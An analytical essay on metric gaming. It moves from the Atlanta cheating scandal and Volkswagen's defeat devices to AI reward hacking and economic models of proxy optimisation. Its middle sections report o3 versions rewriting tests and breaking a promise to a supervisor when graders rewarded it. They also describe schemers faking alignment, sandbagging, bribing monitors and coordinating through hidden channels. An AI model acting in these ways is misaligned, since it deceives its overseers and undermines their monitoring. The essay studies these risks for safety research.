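Some of the concealment began years before the state investigation. In 2006 an investigator working for the district confirmed that staff at Parks Middle School had coached pupils on the actual question from a writing exam. The district left the principal in his post, and he removed three people who had complained or given evidence. That year the share of the school's eighth-graders who passed mathematics rose from 24% to 86%. Hall held the school up as an example to others.

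As outsiders took more interest, the district's leaders did more to keep evidence from them. In July 2009 Hall signed a letter telling the state that an inquiry into another school had found no evidence of cheating, although the inquiry was still under way. Wilson and colleagues concluded that her deputy knew the letter was false and let her sign it. They also found that the head of human resources had ordered earlier drafts of the inquiry's report destroyed, along with a log of complaints that a newspaper had asked to see. She denied it. When an expert Hall had chosen wrote that cheating could explain the unusual scores, Hall deleted his report, and the district told the newspaper it had no copy.

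Staff who spoke up often suffered for it. A test monitor wrote on an official form that he had seen teachers pointing out answers. His area director gave him blank forms and told him to fill them in again without those remarks, because the public could ask to read them. After he reported that pupils at a second school said their teacher had given them answers, the director put a reprimand in his file. A middle school principal noticed that children were arriving with high test scores but were several grades behind. When he raised this at a meeting, a manager berated him, and he resigned after she told him that the district no longer needed him.

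In early 2011 the district announced its own new inquiry into suspicious erasures. The state investigators ordered it to stop because it would interfere with theirs, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 of 12 defendants on charges including racketeering, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*. Hall, who had denied responsibility, died during the trial.

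### Volkswagen's defeat devices

A regulator that wants clean air can't follow every car, so it tests some in a laboratory. Davies (2017) reports that in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted it had installed "defeat devices" in 11 million diesel cars sold worldwide since 2008. About 482,000 of them were in the United States, according to Kalaugher. The devices detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. On the road, the cars emitted more than they should have.

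Barrett, Speth and colleagues, in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device*, calculated the excess emissions in the United States and used known relationships between pollution and illness to estimate how many people would die early. For 2008 to 2015, they estimated 59 early deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150, at a social cost of about $450 million. The interval is wide, as one would expect when nobody can trace the deaths to particular cars. Northwestern University (2016) describes another American estimate with a wide range, from 154 to 660 worsened cases of asthma.

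The toll in Europe was much larger. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen* (2017) estimates 1,200 premature deaths across Europe and a cost of €1.9 billion from the cars sold in Germany alone. About 60% of the cost fell outside Germany, on people whose governments had no say in how Germany checked its cars.

These studies measure the harm but not Volkswagen's gain, so they don't give an externality ratio. As a rough comparison, the American cost works out at about $930 a car, so the harm was greater than the gain unless cheating was worth more than that to Volkswagen on each car sold there. It may have been, if the cars would not have sold without cheating.

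Volkswagen continued to conceal its cheating after the first evidence came out. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests that showed far higher emissions than laboratory tests had. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a repair. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found little improvement. The company admitted the cheating only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included obstruction of justice.

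Each month the company spent making excuses added to the harm, because the cars were still on the road. Barrett and colleagues estimated that fixing all the affected cars in the United States by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 early deaths, more than twice as many as the cars had already caused. So most of the potential harm was still to come when the company confessed.

Other makers' diesel cars, like Volkswagen's, polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The research group ICCT attributes about 11,500 deaths in the European Union in 2015 to this gap, counting diesel vehicles of all makes. Some of the gap may come from weaknesses in the test rather than deliberate cheating, but it suggests that exposing one company did not fix the metric.

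### What limited the damage

Email, Atlanta's schools and the car market all survived. Self-interest probably did little to restrain the people who gamed them, even though a spammer needs people to keep reading email and a teacher needs a school to work in. A single spammer who sent fewer messages would lose sales without noticeably affecting whether people gave up on email.

Outsiders did more to expose the cheating. In both Atlanta and the Volkswagen case, the cheaters controlled much of the evidence but not the people who finally judged it. Atlanta's leaders could punish a teacher or a test monitor, and the commission they set up to investigate the erasures got no confessions, but they could not dismiss the governor or stop a newspaper from comparing scores. Volkswagen wrote the software in its cars, but it could not prevent a university from driving them around with measuring equipment,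 and it needed a certificate that only the regulators could give.

The cover-ups also did harm that the original gaming did not require. A teacher who erases students' wrong answers has no reason to harm a colleague unless that colleague might report it. The people in these cases did not set out to silence anyone, but they did so when exposure threatened what they had gained. Those with the most power over staff and records could do the most to silence others.

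Atlanta and Volkswagen are famous because their cover-ups failed, so they don't show that cheating is usually exposed in time. A successful cover-up would leave no report, and much cheating may go unseen. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt's method used every pupil's responses and still nearly always missed teachers who changed only a few answers.

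## Whether AI systems that game their rewards want the reward

Volkswagen wanted to sell cars, and Atlanta's teachers wanted to keep their jobs. It is harder to say what a language model wants when it rewrites the tests that score its code. Under the motive premise, a gamer values its reward and is indifferent to the principal's loss. An AI system might not fit this premise, either because it doesn't want anything or because it has a larger goal that a high reward helps it reach. These possibilities are hard to tell apart during training, but the difference could matter a good deal once the system is deployed.

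### Three explanations of the same hack

A coding agent that edits its tests so that they pass may be acting out of habit. Training may have reinforced such edits until the agent makes them without representing reward at all.

An AI system that games its reward may want reward on the current episode. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the developer counts the system's reward during training, such as one programming task. Researchers call a system with this goal a reward-seeker. It works out what will score well and does that.

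An AI system that games its rewards may want reward only as a means to a long-term goal. If it scores highly, its developer has no reason to change it and is more likely to deploy it, which may give it more power. Researchers call an AI system a "schemer" if it pretends to share its developer's aims so that it can gain power later.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction. It points out that the most successful systems of all three kinds behave alike in training, because each does whatever training favours most. To tell them apart, one has to change the situation:

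| New situation | Habit | Wish for reward on the episode | Long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that tests no longer count and a reviewer's opinion does | Goes on editing tests until more training changes the habit | Drops the tests and works on the reviewer | The same, as long as a good score serves the goal |
| Nobody is scoring | Edits tests wherever the task looks familiar | Hard to predict: it may act as if in training or fall back on other motives | Pursues the goal if it seems safe to do so |
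| An outsider promises reward | Mostly ignores the offer | Accepts if it believes the promise | Accepts only if this helps the goal |

Real systems probably act from a mix of habit, reward-seeking and scheming. The hopeful argument is barely weakened if habit explains most hacking, because an agent acting from habit, like a reward-seeker, has no interest in the principal's loss. It is also unlikely to carry out a competent plan in circumstances unlike its training, whereas a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get what it wants. Scheming weakens the argument more, because a schemer may need its principal to lose control.

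### Turner's case that reward is not the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to assume a model trained by reinforcement learning wants reward. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the model, and nothing guarantees that the model will come to care about the signal. Textbooks often make the assumption sound obvious by describing reinforcement learning as teaching an agent to maximise its reward.

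A trainer might press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the act. Those computations probably concern rubbish, bins and how to move the robot's arm, so if the robot later finds out how the button works, it has no obvious reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would gradually train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

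Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim at it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. If the only way to get reward is to reach a red object, training favours agents that head for red objects as strongly as agents that head for reward. Proofs that some learning algorithms end up with the most rewarding behaviour assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, where no agent can safely try everything. For example, a person who has never taken cocaine doesn't cross the world to get some, however rewarding it would be.

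By 2025, models were visibly hacking their rewards, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In December he replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. One is trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. The other is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. He thought almost all the observed cases were specification gaming. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* experiment, a model that had chances to alter its own reward did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

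Turner also did not think that a model's written reasoning settles whether it wants reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be imitating what it has read about AI systems, or it may want reward only as a means to something else.

Turner did change his mind about one assumption in his 2022 argument, that an agent would learn to care about other things before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn about reward, and about AI systems that want it, before reinforcement learning starts, so training can reinforce thoughts about reward from the beginning. He also thought it would be easy to make a reward-seeker on purpose, and Anthropic has since done so for research, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026). He still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that both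 reliably prefers reward to finishing its task when it can't have both, and tampers with the reward signal to get it.

One reply is that his distinction is hard to apply. A model told to speed up a program overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. Whether this counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward or only feeds information into it. The models that METR found rewriting their scoring code are a similar case.

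Another reply is that specification gaming can involve a motive quite close to a wish for reward. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes invents tricks that its training never rewarded, provided they seem to count as "solving the task". A fixed habit would not explain these new tricks very well. The model's standard for solving the task appears closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. It need not be a pure reward maximiser, though, and might well leave the reward number alone even if it could overwrite it.

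The motive premise depends more on whether a model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it thinks will score well than on whether it cares about the literal number. Researchers can test for this adjustment by changing the model's beliefs about what scores well.

### Changing what a model believes about its reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be the process that scores the model in training, in a test or in real use. The boat-racing program that circled for points would not count as reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader.

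The easiest method is to mention the grader's preference in the prompt, which sometimes works. A late training version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. But capable models often suspect a trap and do what they think the real evaluator wants. The researchers therefore trained the models further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers, about 4,600 for each belief, that presented the belief as established fact. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never how AI systems behaved, so the models had no AI behavior to simply imitate.

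In early trials, changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. So each model learned that the grader preferred one style and a rival authority preferred the opposite. The rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary EU law. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the rival, f a style and ¬f its opposite, the measure is

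$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where R is how often the model uses style f. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of about zero.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but a weakness in the method could also explain it.

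They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, without safety training. They compared three pairs of coding styles and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. The later versions favoured the grader more strongly over every rival authority, while conflicts between the other authorities changed the models' behaviour comparatively little. The increase in favouring the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

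Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
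|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is hard to explain as a fixed habit of breaking promises, because the late version nearly stopped when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In that case, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. We would expect this from an agent that is indifferent to honesty, as the motive premise says, but not from one that likes to deceive. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

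They also studied two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack programming tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than the hacks themselves. Kimi's result shows that a model can hack its tests with only weak signs of reward-seeking. However, the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leaders, which may have little effect on Kimi.

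The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of a model that is now old. The tasks were mostly short, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked, so failing to find a gap in a new model would prove little. The extra training may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests inserting the belief into the model's written reasoning instead and letting the model continue from there. This would take less work, but it would miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

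The study also cannot distinguish a model that wants reward from one that seeks reward to serve a long-term goal, because both would follow the grader while it is in charge. But the results do count against the idea that hacking is always just a habit.

In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a late version of o3 sometimes gamed its task even when told a human might review its answer, often because it decided the threat was a bluff. Safety training probably reduces this tendency, since the released o3 scored lower for gaming than the versions from before safety training. But gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader even after OpenAI's safety training, so the tendency can survive in released models.

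Evidence from Anthropic's models is weaker, partly because a model may be aware of a grader without caring only about reward. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, both the model's behaviour and its reward changed. A reader's comment on the study's forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the changes were "primarily superficial", mostly in style and presentation.

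The three explanations leave out another motive. *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* (2026) describes a model that often convinces itself that its developers really wanted a bad action. Such a model is, in a sense, trying to help, but training has taught it to confuse what people want with what scores well.

### How reward-seekers differ from schemers

If training does produce reward-seekers, they may be less dangerous than schemers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives several reasons, one of which is that a reward-seeker should reveal itself if a developer offers it enough reward for behaving badly. Carlsmith calls this an "honest test" when the offer is real, as opposed to a trap that deceives the system about its situation. A reward-seeker takes the reward even if it expects the developer to retrain it afterwards, because it cares only about the current episode.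 The developer doesn't know what to offer a schemer, and the schemer may prefer to wait for a better chance.

Suppose no AI system could seize power for at least six months. A reward-seeker that cares only about reward in its current episode would gain nothing by preparing for a takeover if the episode ended before then, and it would report another system's plot if this earned reward. A schemer might start preparing at once, for example by leaving security holes in its developer's code.

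Carlsmith also expects reward-seekers to show what they can do. If a developer asks one to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, success is easy to see, so it has good reason to try. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide its ability. When work is hard to check, both may do it badly, but in different ways. Carlsmith compares the reward-seeker's work to software that impresses a naive boss despite its bugs, and the schemer's to software written to embezzle from the company.

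The contrast between reward-seekers and schemers weakens if episodes are long, as they may be when developers train AI systems for long projects. Some episodes might not have a clear end. A system that wants the record of its reward never to change also has a reason to guard that record indefinitely. And a schemer that greatly fears discovery might avoid all sabotage until it is sure of winning, which would make it about as safe as a reward-seeker until then.

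Honest tests also require the system to believe the offer. The late version of o3 was a poor subject for them because almost any mention of reward led it to speculate at length about what the testers wanted it to think.

### Mallen's fitness-seekers

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that reward on the episode is only one of several things an AI system that games its rewards might want. He calls any AI system a "fitness-seeker" if it aims to do well in training and evaluation, or at something close to that. "Fitness" means success at getting selected, as in evolution.

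One variant cares about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In reinforcement learning, this depends on the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones often counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, and then this variant behaves in training just like a reward-seeker. It may be safer, since it is nearly impossible to take over anything with one action. Another variant, which Mallen calls a deployment influence-seeker, wants to be the system that does the work after training and would give up reward for that.

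Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers. A schemer has to keep track of the fact that it seeks reward only as a means to something else and should stop when that no longer helps. Training never uses this extra step, so it might disappear and leave a system that simply seeks reward.

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) gives reasons why fitness-seekers are safer than schemers. They are often easy to satisfy, because a developer can grant high reward using almost no resources. Each also cares only about the reward for its own episode or action. A reward-seeker that monitors another copy of itself therefore has no direct reason to hide that copy's misconduct, and may earn reward by reporting it. Schemers with a common goal might protect each other.

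Selfishness does not reliably prevent cooperation, as Mallen accepts. Several Atlanta administrators helped hide the same cheating, although each had a separate career to protect. Whoever controlled the reward could also reward every accomplice while giving up almost nothing.

Mallen's third reason is that fitness-seekers tend to get noticed. A reward-seeker can't wait years for a good opportunity, because only the current episode matters to it, and it may not care if someone finds out later. It is therefore likely to hack in strange ways or make desperate attempts to rescue a failing task. Developers have already seen signs of this. But a developer who sees misconduct can still use the system anyway, train harder against the warning signs or fall behind its competitors. Training against the signs may only teach the system to distrust honest tests, or favour a system that hides its motives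 better.

The deployment influence-seeker shows how this could happen. It has good reason to hide anything that might stop the developer from using it, and if it wants the most important work, it is hard to satisfy. In both respects it resembles a schemer, though it doesn't usually plan decades ahead.

### Why the motive may not last

Mallen describes two ways a fairly safe fitness-seeker could become dangerous, besides producing work that only looks good and seizing control to secure its reward. One is that its motive may change while it is in use. Many copies of an AI system may work at once and share notes or stored memories. If one copy adopts an ambitious long-term goal, it has a reason to recruit the others to help it succeed. A copy that only wants reward for its current task has little reason to spread that motive, so the ambitious goal could become the dominant one even if it arises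 only once.

A reward-seeking system could end up in an unfamiliar situation by chance, or because someone sets it a very large task. A series of lies might also lead there, as each cover-up gives the system more to hide. Or the system might realise that nobody is scoring it any more and start to wonder what it wants, and the answer is hard to predict. Meinke, who supervised the OpenAI and Apollo study, thinks a reward-seeker in such a situation might behave very badly, or perfectly well if it asks what a good grader would reward.

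For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. Mallen cites this as a case of a chance trait spreading the way ideas do, but it is a small precedent, since a nickname is very different from a plan to gain power. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that current systems tend to break down over very long tasks, which should make it harder for them to develop stable shared goals. Mallen calls his analysis speculative. His proposed defences include limiting the hidden channels through which copies can communicate and checking their motives throughout use, not only at the start.

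The other danger is manipulation. If an AI system cares only about reward and will do anything for a small amount of it, its developer can easily put it to work, but others can just as easily bribe it. A hostile person or an ambitious AI system could offer it reward for helping to remove its developer's control. The promise would be credible from anyone who seemed likely to win, because keeping it would take very few resources. This also weakens the case for using a reward-seeker as a monitor, since the system it is watching could promise to reward it for staying silent.

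More speculatively, Mallen suggests that nobody may need to make an offer. Whoever ends up in power could reward past helpers, and a system that expected this might side with the likely winner in advance. The system would have to care about rewards that arrive long after its task ends, and one that seeks only reward from the current episode might not. Mallen wants developers to train AI systems to respond only to rewards that the developers control, and to satisfy those systems well enough that they have little reason to accept an outside offer.

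## What happens to the things a metric leaves out

A gamer that wants only its reward may ignore the things its reward doesn't count, or it may use them up. In a well-known economic model, the agent can only ignore them, and in the model's simplest form even a pure gamer is better for the principal than no agent. In a later model from AI research, the agent can also use them up, and the principal's losses can grow without limit. The agent is equally indifferent to these things in both models, so the premise that it wants only its reward doesn't help in choosing between them.

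### A gamer that can only neglect

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this dispute to introduce a model in which the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

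In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total attention given. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it however the employer asks. One of their examples is a builder remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If $t_1$ is the effort spent on detail and $t_2$ the effort spent on punctuality, the job is worth $B(t_1, t_2)$ to the homeowner, and $B(0, t_2) = 0$ because a careless job is worthless however early it finishes.

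Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing early. Without a bonus, the builder does a moderate amount of work and splits it as the homeowner asks. With even a tiny bonus, only the hours spent on finishing early earn extra pay, so the builder spends no time on detail and the job is worth nothing.

They think this helps explain why so many employees get a fixed wage even though their employers could measure some of their work. Burger chains usually pay managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profit, but let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales. Franchisees also own the restaurant's future value, so they have a reason not to sacrifice it for today's sales.

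Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies this reasoning to AI. An agent has a budget of effort to divide among N aspects of quality, such as accuracy, clarity and politeness. More effort on an aspect always improves it, with diminishing returns, and no effort gives a quality of zero. The principal cares about every aspect and gives aspect i the weight $w_i$. The evaluation covers only the first K aspects and gives each of those the weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

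$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers aspect } i \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the principal's real aims. A pure gamer is the limiting case in which λ reaches 1. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each aspect:

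$$D_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{w_i}$$

Every unmeasured aspect has the same index, 1 − λ, and every measured aspect has a higher one. By the paper's Proposition 1, the agent never gives an unmeasured aspect more effort than the principal would choose, and usually gives it less. The principal always ends up with less than the best possible result.

The index also applies to aspects that the evaluation covers but weights badly. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than the developer would like, and accurate ones less, then pleasantness has a higher index than accuracy and the model learns to flatter. A developer can estimate this before release by inspecting its reward model, whereas it is hard to inspect what motivates a human employee. Wang and Huang take an index above 1 to mean too much effort and an index below 1 to mean too little, but this isn't right in general, because total effort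 is fixed and only the ratios between indices matter. If two equally important aspects have indices of 0.9 and 0.5, the first gets too much effort even though its index is below 1.

An example with invented numbers, which come from neither paper, shows how much damage a pure gamer does in this model. An agent has 100 units of effort for two equally important tasks, but the principal measures only one. Each task's output is the square root of the effort spent on it.

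| Agent | Effort on the measured task | Effort on the unmeasured task | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the principal's aims (λ = 0) | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Half driven by the evaluation (λ = 0.5) | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| Pure gamer (λ = 1) | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure gamer leaves the principal about 4 below the best result, but 10 above the result with no agent. The most harm a zero-sum adversary could do is to sit idle, because neither effort nor output can go below zero. The unmeasured task can at worst be neglected, so the damage is bounded, as the premise assumes.

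Neglect can still remove the whole value of a job, as it does in the builder's case, because the homeowner needs both kinds of effort. In the square-root example, good work on one task still has value when the other goes undone.

### More tools, more to neglect

Wang and Huang expect neglect to get worse as AI systems use more tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality (did the agent use it properly?), and many pairs of tools add another (did the agent feed the right output from one into the other?). With T tools, the number of aspects is at least

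$$N(T) \geq T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of T. Their Proposition 2 states that the share of aspects covered by the evaluation falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. Suppose every pair interacts and a developer can afford five checks per tool. With 10 tools, its 50 checks cover 91% of the 55 aspects. With 100 tools, its 500 checks cover only 10% of the 5,050 aspects.

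One overall score for the whole piece of work would leave nothing out if it accurately tracked the weighted sum of all the qualities, which is what the principal wants in Wang and Huang's model. Wang and Huang object that an agent can learn only one direction in which to improve from a single score. This objection seems too quick, because the weighted sum is also a single number. But such a score is hard to produce when nobody can check 5,050 things. Wang and Huang accept that neglect is milder when tasks overlap, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

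They conclude that hacking gets worse "without bound" as the number of tools grows. But they measure loss as the gap between what the principal gets and what a perfect agent would have delivered. That gap can grow because a perfect agent could deliver more with more tools, even though quality can't fall below zero. Their proofs also assume that the agent doesn't tamper with the evaluation.

### A gamer that can also take

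Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that paying workers by the piece may lead them to abuse shared equipment. A worker who runs a machine too hard wears it out to produce more today, which is worse than forgetting to oil it. Their formulas don't distinguish this abuse from neglect, because the machine's expected change in value is zero if the worker gives it no attention, and attention can only raise it.

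*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) lets the agent make this kind of trade with anything the principal values. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the principal's utility, $U(s)$, increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where the cost $C$ also increases with each attribute. No attribute $s_i$ can fall below its floor, $b_i$. The metric can include only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world until the metric is as high as it will go.

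In one example, a company runs a system that recommends content to users. The company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but puts only the first two in the metric. Users' attention is limited. As the system optimises the metric, the company's utility rises, levels off and then falls, because the system keeps moving attention away from diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two attributes the company chooses.

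Theorem 1 describes where this process ends. If the world settles at a state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the metric leaves out.}$$

If an unmeasured attribute were still above its floor, the agent could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a measured attribute. The agent therefore stops only when every unmeasured attribute is at its floor.

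This need not be a disaster, because the floor might be quite comfortable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which a low enough floor guarantees one. For every level of utility u, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \leq 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \geq u\,\}$$

must be compact. A set of points is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't run off to infinity. Here this means roughly that nobody can push the world further and further in any direction without either running out of resources or dropping below u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for any u, any metric that leaves something out and any attribute k that it leaves out, there is some number B such that

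$$b_k < B \ \Rightarrow \ \text{the principal ends up with utility no higher than } u.$$

For any bad outcome, if the lowest possible value of just one unmeasured attribute is low enough, the gamer will cause an outcome at least as bad.

The condition fails if some trade stays worthwhile however far it is taken. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, which examines when maximising a proxy does harm, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y. Resources limit x + y to at most 5, and utility is x + 2y. For each unit moved from x to y, the principal loses 1 unit of utility and gains 2, however low x already is, so a gamer rewarded for y does exactly what the principal would want. Most real trades are probably not like this. People value an extra hour of entertainment less after they have had ten, and giving up sleep to get it hurts more the less they sleep.

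A second set of invented numbers, again from neither paper, shows how the damage grows. A principal values four goods, each of which stands at 0 before the agent starts, and there are enough resources for them to add up to 20. The principal's utility is

$$U(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{-s_i}$$

U can never rise above zero. It falls more for a loss than it rises for an equal gain, so raising a good from 0 to 3 adds 0.95, but lowering it from 0 to −3 subtracts 19. The metric counts two of the four goods the same way U does and leaves out the other two. The gamer lowers the unmeasured goods to their minimum and splits everything else between the measured ones, while a zero-sum adversary lowers all four to their minimum.

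| Floor under each good | Nobody acts | Best possible | Gamer | Zero-sum adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −0.03 | −2 | −4 |
| −3 | −4 | −0.03 | −40.2 | −80.3 |
| −10 | −4 | −0.03 | −44,053 | −88,106 |

Measured against the best possible result, the gamer always does about half as much damage as the adversary, because it ruins two of the four goods. The divergence premise therefore holds in every row, since the action that earns the most reward is never the most harmful one. But the premise doesn't limit the damage, which keeps growing as the floor drops.

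### How far there is to fall

The first row of the table looks much like the economists' model. Having the gamer is better than having nobody, and the worst the adversary can do is sit idle. With a floor of −3, the same gamer, with the same metric and motive, is ten times worse than having nobody.

The two models therefore differ on whether the unmeasured things can fall below their starting level. In the economists' model, an idle agent leaves every quality at zero, which is also the lowest possible value, so the agent can't reduce any of them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world can begin with something in it that the agent could convert into a higher score.

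The starting point matters as much as the floor. In another of Neth's examples, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, both of which have a floor of 0, and the metric counts only happiness. Gaming the metric raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0, for a total of about 4.25. That is slightly better than the original total of 4 if both began at 2, but much worse than the original 6 if both began at 3. Neth uses the first case to point out that Theorem 2 doesn't prove that gaming a metric lowers utility, only that it would if the floor were low enough.

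Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, the theorem doesn't apply, although optimising the wrong thing may still do serious harm. Such a limit would give a defender of the hopeful argument a cap on the damage, but that cap could be the loss of everything the principal has.

Many real agents can both neglect what a metric leaves out and take away from it. A teacher who drops essay-writing to drill for the exam is neglecting it, whereas the false scores in Atlanta deprived children of extra lessons they were already entitled to. A chatbot that answers a history question carelessly has only done a poor job, but a coding agent with access to a company's files can delete existing work. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs, which would in effect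 limit how much it can take away.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger version of the same idea. If the agent had to keep every unmeasured attribute unchanged, and the metric valued the measured ones correctly, any gain in the metric would be a real gain. This would restore the safety of the economists' model. But they admit that it is hard to make an agent leave many attributes alone when nobody has listed them.

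Including every attribute in the metric doesn't guarantee safety either, because the metric may still get the trade-offs wrong. Cross and colleagues study proxies that reward every attribute the humans care about, but trade them off at different rates than the humans would. For instance, a restaurant's agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many meals as possible with no regard for quality. Cross and colleagues define the optimising states as those in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Their Theorem 6.1 states that some such proxy leads to an outcome worth η or less to the humans if and only if at least one optimising state is worth η or less to them.

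In the example with four goods, suppose the metric adds up all four but gives the last 1.01 times the weight of the others. If no good can fall below −3, the agent drives the first three down to that floor and puts everything into the last. The principal's utility is then about −60, worse than the −40.2 from a metric that ignored two of the goods. The weights are only slightly wrong, but the metric also counts every extra unit of a good equally, even though an extra unit matters less when there is already plenty. Like the railway example, the theorem shows that bad proxies exist but not how common they are.

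### Changing the metric in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let the principal update the metric over time. At regular intervals, the principal checks the state of the world and then keeps the metric, replaces it or switches the agent off.

This doesn't help against every agent. In the worst case, the agent might destroy a huge amount of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score before the principal's first check. Their Proposition 3 shows that a principal who wants to be safe against such an agent should switch it off immediately and accept no gain. So they also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing and lowers an unmeasured attribute only when this frees resources for a measured one.

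With an efficient agent, the principal can make steady progress by always measuring what is currently most valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}\right)^{-1}$$

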